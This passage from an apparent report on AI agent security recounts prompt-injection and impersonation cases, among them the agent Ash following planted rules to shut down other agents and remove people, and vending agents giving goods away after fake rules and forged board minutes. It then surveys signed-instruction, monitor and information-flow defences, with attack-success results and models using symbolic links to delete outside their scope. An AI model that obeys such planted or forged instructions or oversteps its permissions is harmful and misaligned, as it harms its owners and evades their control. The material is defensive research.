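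Ash also failed to delegate authority safely. A researcher persuaded it to help write a set of rules for its Discord server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The rules may have been harmless at first, but the researcher could still edit them online, and by saving a link instead of a copy, Ash had accepted every future edit as well. Later additions led Ash to try to shut down other agents and to remove people from the server. Ash also shared the link with another agent without being asked.

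The agents did resist some attacks. One agent refused more than 14 variations of a request that came with fake administrator tags, which it described as "words in angle brackets". Two others, Doug and Mira, received an email from a researcher posing as their owner, Andy, and claiming that an impostor had taken over Andy's Discord and email accounts. Both agents correctly rejected the email but then asked Andy's Discord account for confirmation. An impostor in control of that account would also have claimed to be Andy. The New York Fed made the same mistake when it sent its queries to Bangladesh Bank over SWIFT.

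Doug and Mira also took their agreement with each other as extra confirmation, although both were relying on the same Discord account. When the researcher offered other kinds of proof, they rejected those too. That was reasonable with an impostor, but a real owner who had lost both accounts could not have regained control. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and did not measure how often. Several researchers had tried and failed to impersonate Ash's owner before one of them found the private-channel method.

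Journalists had similar success with an AI shopkeeper. The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), an article by Joanna Stern that To Vima republished, describes a three-week trial in the newspaper's office. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs supplied an agent called Claudius, which ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, with instructions to make a profit. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius then cut every price to zero.

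For the second round, Anthropic installed a newer model and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's chief executive. The two agents resisted for a while, but then the reporter Katherine Long produced a forged document about the company's legal purpose and forged board minutes. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

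Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as conversation filled its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic added that the model had fewer safeguards than the models it offers the public. Both may explain some of the agent's generosity. But even an attentive agent with a short conversation history would have needed a list of the board's members from someone other than a customer.

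## Cryptographically signed instructions for AI agents

Katherine Long's forged board minutes fooled two vending-machine agents because a document's wording cannot show who wrote it. Cryptography can provide that evidence by adding a tag to each instruction, a number computed from the text and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce the right tag, and the tag stops matching if anyone changes the text. Software can check the tag without judging how official the instruction sounds.

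### How the tags work

The usual signing methods start with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number called a digest. Changing one character gives a completely different digest, and for good hash functions nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.

A message authentication code, or MAC, uses a single random secret key, which the finance director's computer and the company's payment software both hold. The director's computer combines the key with the order to produce a tag, and the payment software repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the tags match, the order is intact and came from someone who holds the key. But the tag can't settle a later dispute between the two sides, because whoever runs the payment software could also have produced it.

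A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The director keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and hands out the public key, which can only check them. An auditor can therefore verify an order without being able to forge one, and a thief who breaks into the payment software won't find a key there that can sign orders.

Here is a toy version of RSA, a long-established signature method:

1. **Key generation.** The director's computer picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiplies them to get 33. From the primes it works out a matching pair of exponents, 3 and 7. The public key is 3 together with 33, and the private key is 7.
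2. **Signing.** The digest of the order is, say, 4. The computer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature.
3. **Verifying.** The payment software cubes 16, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. This matches the digest, so the signature is valid.

If a thief changes the account number and the digest becomes 5, the signature still decodes to 4, so the check fails. A thief who wants the private key has to split 33 into its two primes. That is easy for 33, but there is no publicly known practical way to do it for a well-chosen 600-digit number.

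In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, a valid signature establishes that key K says *pay*. The company still needs to know that K speaks for the director and that the director controls *pay*. It has to take the director's public key from its own records, just as the clerk has to call a number already on file, because a thief can easily send a new public key along with an order that verifies against it.

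### A signed payment order

The director's order to pay the supplier might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Finance director |
| Action | Pay invoice 1182 |
| Amount | 48,000.00 USD |
| Payee | The supplier's account number, in full |
| Unique number | 70925 |
| Expiry | 17:00 on December 8, 2026 |
| Tag | The director's signature over every field above |

A thief could try to misuse it in several ways:

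| What the payment software receives | Which check fails |
|---|---|
| **Forged:** a new order with an invented tag, or one made with the thief's own key | The signature does not match the director's public key |
| **Altered:** the director's order with a different account number | The signature does not match the new digest |
| **Replayed:** an exact copy of an order the company has already paid | The signature is valid, but the unique number is on the list of used ones |
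| **Expired:** a genuine order that nobody used, sent a month late | The signature and number pass, but the expiry time has gone by |
| **Out of scope:** a genuine, current order from the director to change a supplier's bank details | Everything else passes, but the company's rules don't let the director order this |

Cryptography alone detects only forged and altered orders. To detect replayed, expired and unauthorized orders, the software also needs a record of past orders, a clock and a list of permissions. It must check whether an order's unique number has been used and mark it as used in a single step, or two copies that arrive at the same moment could both pass. The software can delete the number once the order expires, which keeps the record short.

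Both sides also have to write the order exactly the same way before they compute the digest, because "48,000.00" and "48000" produce different digests. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI agents, prescribes one fixed form for the data that parties sign.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) adds two more fields to each request, one for the circumstances in which the agent is acting and one for the version of the policy that applies. Including the version means that proof of permission under an old policy isn't accepted under a new one. The paper's prototype lets an agent prove that a request satisfies a policy without revealing the private facts used to decide this, such as the agent's clearance level. The prototype does not yet cover the agent's circumstances.

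As with dynamic linking, the company would still need to call the supplier, because the director could believe the thief's email and sign an order with the thief's account number.

### Where the check has to run

Ordinary code has to check the signature and act on the result, whatever the model concludes. If the host software writes "signature valid" above a genuine instruction, an attacker can write the same words above a forged one, and the model receives both as text.

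The code can check an order before the model reads it and withhold anything that fails. This keeps out forged orders, but the model may still do the wrong thing after reading a genuine one. Suppose the agent receives the director's signed order together with an invoice in which a thief has hidden a different account number. The order passes the check, and the agent pays the thief. To prevent this, the code must also compare the agent's proposed payment with the signed order immediately before the payment tool runs. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández treat a similar gap as an open problem, because proof that a request was permissible does not prove that the agent carried out that request.

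In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) reject giving the agent a signature checker as one of its tools, because the agent would decide when to call it. An agent that has followed a planted instruction can skip the check.

### Early schemes that put tags in the prompt

Two proposals from 2024 relied on the model to follow the tags. One of them, Signed-Prompt, replaced sensitive command words, such as "delete", with secret substitutes that only authorized users' software would produce. As with a safe word, anyone who learns the substitute can use it, and it does not protect details such as the amount or payee of a payment.

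FATH asked the model to sort its output into tagged authorized and unauthorized sections, and the host software accepted the last authorized section. Weng and colleagues attacked it by planting text that told the model to put the attacker's answer in the authorized section even if it noticed the attack. The stronger version of their attack succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-5-Chat and 49% against DeepSeek-V4-Flash in question-answering tests. The attacker did not need to forge the tags because the model itself placed the attacker's answer between genuine ones. FATH had held the success rate of standard attacks, which did not target its tags, to 2.8% on DeepSeek-Chat, so testing with only those attacks could easily have missed the problem.

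Some later designs still depend partly on the model. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) places short hashes and security rules in the prompt and tells the model to distrust outside content. It also proposes using ordinary code to enforce limits on tools. One of its examples is an invoice with a hidden instruction to replace the supplier's bank account. The paper reports no tests and doesn't explain who would hold a secret key for the hashes. Without a key, anyone who changes a text can compute a new hash for it. The paper acknowledges that models may interpret the rules differently and that small models may not reason well enough to follow them.

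### Signing a list of steps

Weng and colleagues' system, Neural Cryptographic Services (NCS), assumes that an attacker may take complete control of the model. The model can propose any tool call, but a gate outside the model allows only those that fit a list of steps a staff member has signed in advance.

For the clerk's job, the list might have four blocks. Block 1 describes the whole task, block 2 fetches invoice 1182, block 3 pays $48,000 to the supplier's account and block 4 files the receipt. Each step names a tool and fixes its arguments, or leaves a slot with limits, such as a choice from an approved list. The employee's software prepares the blocks from last to first:

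1. It marks block 4 as the end by attaching a string of zeros.
2. It computes the digest of block 4 and attaches it to block 3.
3. It computes the digest of block 3, including the attached digest, and attaches it to block 2. It then does the same for blocks 2 and 1.
4. It signs the digest of block 1 together with the number of blocks. This signed part is the head of the list.

One signature now protects all the steps and their order. If a thief changes the account in block 3, that block's digest no longer matches the one stored in block 2. Correcting block 2 breaks the match with block 1, and correcting block 1 breaks the match with the signed head.

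When the agent runs, the gate first verifies the head. It then takes one block at a time, checks its digest and releases that step to the model. The model proposes a tool call, and the gate compares the call with the released step. It releases the next block only after the call has gone through. In the notation of Weng and colleagues, the gate allows action *a* at step *i* only if

Verify(Head) = 1, Verify(*Tᵢ*) = 1 and Satisfy(*Tᵢ*, *a*) = 1,

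where *Tᵢ* is the signed description of the step. They prove that a hijacked model can get an action outside the signed steps through the gate only by forging a signature or finding two texts with the same digest. The proof assumes that staff keep their keys safe.

The comparison has to allow harmless differences but not dangerous ones. Account numbers must match character for character. The gate ignores the order of a list when order doesn't matter. For invoice lines, it ignores order but counts repeats, because two identical $500 charges are not the same as one.

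Weng and colleagues also tested which parts of the system were necessary. They altered a signed list of five steps by swapping two blocks, changing one byte or adding an unsigned block at the end. Checking only the signed head missed all three changes. Checking the chain of digests detected them, but only comparing tool calls with the signed steps kept the agent from acting on anything unsigned.

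### How well the signed list works

The main test used AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel, chat and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. Each cell gives the result without NCS, then with it:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 83.3% → 75.0% | 55.6% → 69.4% |
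| GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% → 8.3% | 50.0% → 44.4% | 41.7% → 33.3% |
| GPT-5 Reasoning | 0% → 0% | 69.4% → 75.0% | 63.9% → 75.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 69.4% → 0% | 58.3% → 58.3% | 30.6% → 50.0% |

The remaining 8.3% came from one attack that aimed only to make the model mention a certain hotel. NCS doesn't stop this because it controls what an agent does with its tools. Every figure in the table is a multiple of 1/36, so each model probably faced only about 36 cases per condition. The small changes in completed tasks deserve caution, since DeepSeek-Chat's drop from 83.3% to 75.0% would be three tasks.

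A second test more closely resembled the clerk's email. In 85 cases, the agent had a legitimate payment to make, and planted text contained an instruction to use the same payment tool with a different recipient or amount. Without NCS, DeepSeek-Chat made the attacker's payment in 51.8% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in all of them. GPT-5 Reasoning did so in only 9.4%, mostly because it usually failed to produce a usable payment call. Of the 12 payments it attempted, eight were the attacker's. With NCS, no attack succeeded on any model. This is expected because the gate holds a signed copy of the correct payment, so the test mainly confirms that the code works.

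The researchers also used automatically optimised attacks, which raised the success rate against an undefended Llama3-8B from 3% to 84%. With NCS in place, the model still called the attacker's chosen tool 76% of the time, but the gate blocked all of those calls.

On 30 longer tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, the agent fully completed five without NCS and four with it. When the researchers planted malicious files, the agent without NCS followed their instructions in six tasks and completed one task. With NCS, the agent followed none of the malicious instructions and completed four tasks.

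The cryptography adds almost no delay. Checking a five-step list took less than 1.2 milliseconds, while a model may take several seconds to respond. Under attack, however, runs took about 18 times as long, because the gate kept blocking calls and the agent had to plan again.

It is less clear how much of the protection comes from the signatures. Progent, which restricts tool calls by written policies without signing each step, performed about as well on several models. In these tests, attackers could plant text for the agent to read but could not edit the rules. Signing the steps matters more when someone could tamper with them on their way from the employee to the gate.

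NCS also leaves part of the authorization to other systems. Weng and colleagues assume that a company already records what each employee may do, but they have not yet connected those records to their gate. A payment order with a junior clerk's valid signature could therefore pass unless another system checks whether that clerk may order the payment.

### Prompts that inherit limits

A signed list suits work that someone can plan in detail. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system that lets the agent devise its own steps but limits what each step may do. Every prompt carries its text, a policy, its own signature, the signature of the prompt it came from, and a copy of the original request that started the chain.

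When the agent derives a new prompt, the system combines the policies of the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation. The new prompt may use a resource only if all three policies allow it and none forbids it. Where limits differ, the strictest applies. Permissions can therefore stay the same or shrink from one prompt to the next, but not grow.

Suppose a manager asks the agent to process today's invoices, under a policy that allows payments to existing accounts but forbids changes to supplier records. The agent derives a prompt to read invoice 1182, which contains a hidden instruction to update the supplier's account. The agent may then derive a prompt to make that update, but the new prompt inherits the original prohibition, and a checkpoint in front of the supplier records blocks it. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that this holds however many steps the agent inserts. The proof is short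 because combining policies this way can only shorten the list of allowed actions and lengthen the list of forbidden ones.

To stop replays, each request carries a sequence number that must match the current state of the agent's session. A chain of digests also protects the agent's memory. If an outsider inserts the line "The user is an administrator," the chain no longer matches. But the chain doesn't verify that the contents of memory are true. If the agent fetches a forged email through a permitted tool, the email is added to memory in the normal way and the digests still match.

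The agent signs the prompts, including the first one, with its own key, so the signature on the manager's request shows only that the agent's software recorded those words under the manager's account. In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, the agent is quoting the manager, so the company must trust the agent's software as well. A hijacked agent can also sign a harmful prompt. The inherited policy limits the damage, but Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that it doesn't prevent an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately has.

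They report detecting 100% of representative attacks in six categories, with no false alarms and 1.8% overhead. These results are hard to assess because the paper names no public test set, doesn't state how many attacks were tried and gives no figures for how many ordinary tasks the agents could still complete. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, and the system extends a platform of the same name. In one of the six categories, attackers reword a forbidden request. Detecting these attacks relies on a language model to score how far a step has drifted from the original request, and the paper classes that layer as advisory. It also describes policy writing as the system's biggest limitation, since signatures enforce a policy even if it was written carelessly.

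### Delegating a purchase to an agent

In authenticated delegation, a person signs a statement authorizing a particular agent to act for them within stated limits. This is a narrower, signed version of the handoff rule, which lets the director appoint someone to speak for them. According to *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), South and colleagues argued for authenticated delegation in a 2025 position paper that connected it to identity systems already in use.

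Payment companies have developed the idea furthest. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy specific items, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them.

If the buyer is present, the process is fairly simple:

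1. The agent assembles a purchase, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, including the price.
2. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows the purchase to the buyer.
3. The buyer approves it, and the signed mandates include a digest of that exact checkout.
4. The merchant and the payment companies verify their mandates in ordinary code before completing the sale.

The buyer can also authorize a purchase in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The buyer signs *open* mandates that state the conditions and include the agent's public key. When the agent finds the shoes for $95, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its private key. The merchant and payment companies check both signatures and confirm that the purchase meets the buyer's conditions. A thief who copies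 an open mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.

The specification treats the agent as a possible attacker, but at least one safeguard relies on the agent's cooperation. To prevent an agent from using one open mandate for several purchases, the rules forbid it to present the mandate again until it receives a rejection for the previous attempt. A merchant who sees only one of the purchases can't tell whether the agent has broken this rule, though a payment company that sees and keeps track of all of them is better placed to notice.

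AP2's signatures don't cover how the agent turned the buyer's wishes into the wording of a mandate, and the specification leaves this out of scope. If the agent misunderstands a request and the buyer approves the screen without reading it, every signature will still be valid. Verifiers may also accept a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list instead of one made with the buyer's own key, in which case they rely on the provider's word that the buyer approved. The specification also leaves out delegation from one shopping agent to another and the procedure for resolving disputes, although the mandates can serve as evidence.

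If the clerk's company paid its suppliers this way, a thief could no longer redirect a payment just by emailing a new account number. The thief would need the supplier's signing key or have to persuade the company to accept a new key as the supplier's. The company would therefore have to confirm key changes as carefully as it now confirms bank account changes.

In March 2026, Mastercard introduced a related standard with Google called Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-resistant record of what a user authorized. Legal Context Protocol, a third-party guide, describes three layers of signatures. The card issuer signs a credential that links the customer to a card and lasts about a year. The customer signs the limits on a purchase, which last about 15 minutes if the customer is buying immediately. If the agent is to act alone, the limits last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent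 also signs its final action. These signatures show that an action fell within the customer's limits, but the agent may still have made a poor choice within them.

Neither standard is final. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* is a version 0.1 draft. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops login standards. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* says the move would keep the protocol independent of any one platform. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance said that contributions from Google and Mastercard would be a starting point for its own specifications, which a group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is writing. In August, AP2's documentation still described that work as ongoing.

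### Taking authority back

A signature remains valid after the signer leaves the company. The order the director signed on Monday still verifies on Friday, even if the company dismissed the director on Wednesday. The company can give orders short lifetimes, and AP2 recommends the shortest that will let the agent finish its task. The company can also have the gate check a current list of withdrawn keys and permissions, but the gate then needs a reliable connection to that list.

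Revocation becomes harder when people and agents pass permissions on. Choi and colleagues describe an agent that has scheduled a data export. It received permission from its manager, who received it from the organisation. The organisation then revokes the manager's permission. The export should stop unless the organisation had also authorised the agent directly. Before the revocation, a list of who may do what would look the same whether or not it had.

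The system therefore has to record who granted each permission as well as who holds it. Choi and colleagues found that the memory required grows with the number of agents if nobody can revoke permissions, and with the square of that number if they can. For example, if an organisation passes one permission down a chain of ten agents, each authorizing the next, there are 45 possible extra grants that skip agents in the chain, such as one from the organisation directly to the fifth agent. None of them would change who has access now, but any of them may determine who keeps access after a revocation. Since each grant may or may not have been made, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible histories that give the same agents access today but can require different decisions later.

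A database can easily store 45 yes-or-no facts, but a language model that keeps its own notes is less reliable. Choi and colleagues gave models pairs of cases with opposite correct answers and counted a pair only if the model got both right. Working from notes they had updated themselves, Qwen3.6 got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma 4 got 61. With an exact record of the grants, they got 94 and 88. Some notes lacked necessary facts, and in other cases the notes were adequate but the model still answered incorrectly.

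The researchers then compared a gate that enforced the record with one that only gave advice. In 128 runs under each arrangement, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions. All eight took effect under the advisory gate, and none did under the enforcing one. Qwen answered no pair correctly under either arrangement, so the enforcing gate did not improve the model's judgment. The experiment assumed that the gate's record was up to date. If a dismissal is recorded an hour late, the gate could allow payments during that hour.

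### Stolen keys and unplanned steps

A thief with the director's private key can sign orders that no mathematical check can distinguish from the director's own. Companies can keep keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. This prevents thieves from copying the key, but one who controls the director's computer may still be able to send the device an order to sign, much as the thieves at Bangladesh Bank sent orders over the bank's genuine SWIFT connection. A false display can also lead key holders to sign something they didn't intend to, as happened at Bybit.

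After a signing key is stolen, the company has to revoke it, replace it everywhere and decide which earlier orders to honour. It can't rely on the dates in the orders, because anyone who holds the key can backdate one. It needs a separate log of when each order arrived, kept where the thief can't reach it.

Keys held by agents need similar care, since an agent that buys things while its owner is away must be able to sign without asking. An attacker who hijacks the agent may get valid signatures without seeing the key. The damage then depends on the limits the owner signed and how soon they expire.

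Signing steps in advance also makes an agent less adaptable. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended work, such as free-form research and coding, because nobody can list the steps beforehand. Even routine invoices can change. If the supplier delivers less than the company ordered and sends a corrected invoice for $46,000, a signed order for exactly $48,000 no longer matches, and the director has to sign another. The director could avoid this by authorizing the agent to pay any amount to any account an invoice names, but then the agent would also pay the thief's invoice. A more careful order would fix the supplier's account and set a maximum of $48,000, so that the agent could pay the corrected invoice but couldn't send money to the thief's account.

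## Enforcing permissions outside the model

The gates that compare an agent's tool calls with signed orders are examples of a reference monitor, a concept from older access control theory. The system carries out an action the model proposes only if the monitor allows it. A monitor can also enforce permits and general rules, so nobody has to sign every order or step in advance.

### The agent tries to pay the thief

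Some monitors use capability tokens, which apply Hardy's idea to agents. A capability token is an unforgeable, expiring permit for a stated action on a stated object. In the clerk's job, it could work like this:

1. A manager asks the agent to pay invoice 1182. Before the model runs, the company's software issues a token for one payment of up to $48,000 to the supplier's account on file, valid until 17:00. The model never receives the token.
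2. The agent reads the thief's email and concludes that the director has approved a new account.
3. The agent proposes a payment to that account.
4. The monitor compares the account number in the proposed call with the one in the token. They differ.
5. The monitor refuses the call and tells the agent why. The payment system never receives the order.

The agent may try again and explain that the director is about to board a flight, but the monitor has no input for explanations. If the agent first tries to change the supplier's bank details, the monitor blocks that too, because no token covers it. Even if the thief fully persuades the agent, he gets no money as long as the account on file really is the supplier's.

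A monitor can make limited use of an agent's reasons. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which the agent fills in a form stating the purpose, expected effect and risk of each call. A server compares these claims with its own records. It refuses the call if they conflict and sends uncertain cases for review, but a matching explanation never gives the agent additional permissions.

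The monitor is useless if the agent can bypass it to reach the payment system. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that the agent holds no passwords or keys for its tools. A gateway adds them to a call after approving it.

### Three ways to decide what the agent may do

A token is easy to write for one known invoice but harder to write if the manager says "process today's invoices", because that request doesn't name the accounts. Three well-known designs deal with this differently.

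CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes the main parts. One model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program, for example to fetch each invoice, look up the supplier and pay. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. A second model extracts details from the untrusted documents. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks those records against a policy before every tool call.

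A hidden instruction in an invoice can't add a step, because the program is already written. It can still change a value, such as the account number. The company can set a policy that blocks payments to any account number that came from an incoming invoice.

The drawback is that the first model has to write code for documents it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to teams of agents, found that the agents needed a description of each tool's output format in advance to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Developers need to write these descriptions only once for each set of tools.

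*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, a Microsoft system that lets an agent plan as it goes but labels all data by trust and secrecy. Combined data takes the stricter label, so a summary of a trusted order and an untrusted email is untrusted. Similarly, if Ann, Bob and Carla may read one file, and Bob, Carla and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carla may read a text based on both. The policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the agent chose it based on trusted data, so an agent that has read the thief's email can no longer make payments.

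That rule alone would stop a lot of office work, so Fides can store the email in a variable without showing it to the planning model. The agent can forward the variable unread, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, it is too short to carry an instruction, and a company may decide to let the agent act on it. But the answer can still be wrong, because an isolated model that reads the forged email could easily answer yes when asked whether the director has approved the new account.

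CaMeL and Fides both keep untrusted text away from the model that plans, a pattern that *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to a 2023 proposal by Willison. Progent leaves the agent unchanged and checks its tool calls against rules. In *Progent* (2025), Shi, He and colleagues describe rules that each name a tool, allow or forbid it, and set conditions on its arguments. One rule might allow payments only to accounts on a list. Rules that forbid a call take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule covers.

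A language model writes Progent's first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, then determines whether the new rules would permit any call that the old ones did not. Changes that would do so need approval, and the rest take effect automatically. The thief's email might lead the model to propose a rule allowing payments to the new account, and the solver would flag it. But a company can set Progent to approve such changes automatically, in which case the payment would go through.

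### Early scores and later tests

The first results on AgentDojo, the collection of simulated office and banking tasks, were encouraging. In the original tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and had little effect on ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the rules in that test, so the approval step contributed nothing. When a person reviewed the rules instead, no attack succeeded.

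Fides also stopped every attack, while 152 succeeded against an ordinary GPT-4o agent. But Fides completed far fewer tasks. Without any attack, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 98.8% to 52.5%, and of chat tasks from 93.3% to 47.6%. Many of the failures were intentional, because banking tasks often ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and Fides is designed to prevent an untrusted file from triggering a payment. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, recovered some of the loss on other tasks. Costa and colleagues had an advantage that a company would lack, because they knew which data fields the benchmark's attacks used and labelled those fields as untrusted.

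One task shows that an agent can act only on trusted data and still decide badly. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. Fides hid the transaction descriptions, which were untrusted, so the agent relied on the amounts, flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success, and the agent broke no rules.

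Researchers have since tested CaMeL and Progent on other models. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran them on 15 open-weight models, 13 of them small, and compared them with CapLite, their own design:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.66% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
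| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL and Progent failed in different ways. CaMeL's models often wrote programs that would not run, in 68% of cases for one model, so tasks went unfinished but very few attacks succeeded. Progent's models wrote rules that were too loose, and at least one attack got through on 14 of the 15 models. Within the Qwen3 family, the share of attacks that beat Progent rose from 3.0% on the smallest model to 14.2% on the largest, because larger models followed planted instructions more readily and the rules they wrote did not offset this.

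In CapLite, code rather than the model derives the rules from the tool descriptions, and a payment can go only to an account stated in the user's own request. If the manager just says "pay invoice 1182", CapLite has to ask the manager to confirm the account. The test counted every such question as a failure, so the results may somewhat understate how useful CapLite would be in an office where someone answers.

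*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences on newly written attacks. Without a defence, 17.5% of attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, only 2.5% did, but it completed only 27.5% of the tasks. With PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and 90% of the tasks were completed. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been only 40 cases, and the difference between CaMeL and PromptArmor would then be two successful attacks.

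Tests that use fixed attacks can also make a defence look stronger than it is, since a real attacker who fails will try different wording. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text, using only reports of which versions had worked. Five defences had stopped nearly all the standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks got past every one except Progent. One filter that had blocked every standard attack let through 28% of the rewritten ones. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained than when the user had named the action.

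*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attacked the model that writes Progent's rules, which in this test was a small one, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent again withstood the attack, but *guardscope* (2026) points out that the test used a single attack template. Progent's success here is hard to reconcile with the tests by Xu and colleagues, in which hundreds of attacks beat it. Its protection probably depends a lot on which model writes the rules and what the attack looks like.

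### Leong's monitor

Leong, whose experiments showed that models resist forged records unevenly, also built a monitor with two checks and tested it in October 2026. The first check lets a record into the model's context only if the record carries a valid tag. The second allows a deletion only if the company's software holds a token for the folder affected.

The test had nine scenarios, each run 50 times on three models, for 1,350 trials. In five scenarios, the record had a tag made with the wrong key, altered text, an expired date, a reused number, or no tag. The monitor rejected all 750 of these records. In the other four scenarios, the model received a valid record and could try to delete files. No model managed to delete a file that a token didn't cover in any trial.

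These results mostly show that the code works as intended. The 750 rejections, more than half of the 1,350 trials, happened before any model was called. A tag made with the wrong key fails the check by design, so repeating the test adds little. The 83 cases where a model holding a token tried to delete something outside its scope are more informative. The monitor stopped all 83, but the attempts came from a small set of prepared texts, and no attacker studied the monitor and adjusted to it.

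Testing the code was still worthwhile. In 34 of the 83 attempts, the model used a symbolic link, a shortcut that appeared to be inside the permitted folder but led out of it. An earlier version of the monitor checked only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34. The new version followed the link before checking. In another test, a record dated ten minutes in the future passed the check for expired records because its age came out negative, and Leong fixed that too.

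The monitor could not stop an attacker who asked for something the token allowed. In 42 trials, a legitimate tool had signed a record containing the attacker's request for a deletion inside the permitted folder. The models carried out the request in 31 of them. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with a valid signature and a valid token. The count rose from 31 to 36 when Leong allowed longer replies, because one model had been reaching the length limit before it finished.

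A payment agent has the same weakness. If its token covers any supplier on file up to $50,000, a dishonest supplier can send an invoice for goods that never arrived, and the monitor will let the agent pay it. To refuse that payment, a monitor would need to know more than the tool, the amount and the account. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, argue that the same action can be legitimate or a violation depending on who asked for it and why. A full check would establish whether the agent's task is authorized, whether the action serves that task, whether the instruction came from an authenticated source, and whether information goes only where it is allowed to. They define ideal functions that would answer these questions, but acknowledge that perfect versions may not exist.

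### Zero trust for agents

Companies can combine these checks with the zero-trust practice of evaluating every request. Ali and colleagues measured what each layer adds, using 2,000 invented requests, 1,093 of them attacks:

| Layers in place | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Permissions by job role | 67.4% |
| Plus a rule separating each customer's data | 72.3% |
| Plus further rules and a risk score | 74.6% |
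| Plus signed credentials | 75.3% |

The last step stopped only eight more attacks, which the rules and the risk score had both missed. Each request came from a plausible role and asked for a permitted tool, but its credential was forged or taken from another request. A separate check for tampering with the software that would carry out the request caught the same eight. Of the attacks that corrupted an agent's memory, 58% got past every layer because they asked for things the agent was allowed to do. Ali and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the percentages are weak evidence about real offices.

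Their second test, on AgentDojo, used a rule that a payment or message may go only to a destination that the user named or that the organisation already had on file. In the clerk's case, this rule would block a payment to the thief's new account. Together with a rule for high-risk actions such as deletions, it blocked 523 of 588 attacks, including 143 of 144 in banking. Most of the missed attacks, such as sending a phishing link to a real colleague, involved no new destination. The researchers replayed prepared tool calls instead of running a live model, so they could not see how an agent would react to a refusal.

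*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers, where many users share files and machines. AEGIS gives each agent a profile of the files, network addresses, tools and data volumes its job requires. Software on each machine monitors the agent's actions and sends a signed report to a central verifier every second. If the agent acts outside its profile, AEGIS can slow it down, cut off its access to files, or suspend or end the job.

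AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack the researchers staged, typically after half a second, when at most a few hundred bytes had leaked. It raised no false alarms in a small sample of 42 ordinary actions. A half-second delay is short enough to interrupt the theft of a large dataset, but too long to stop a bank transfer that the agent completes in a single call, so a payment agent also needs a check before the action.

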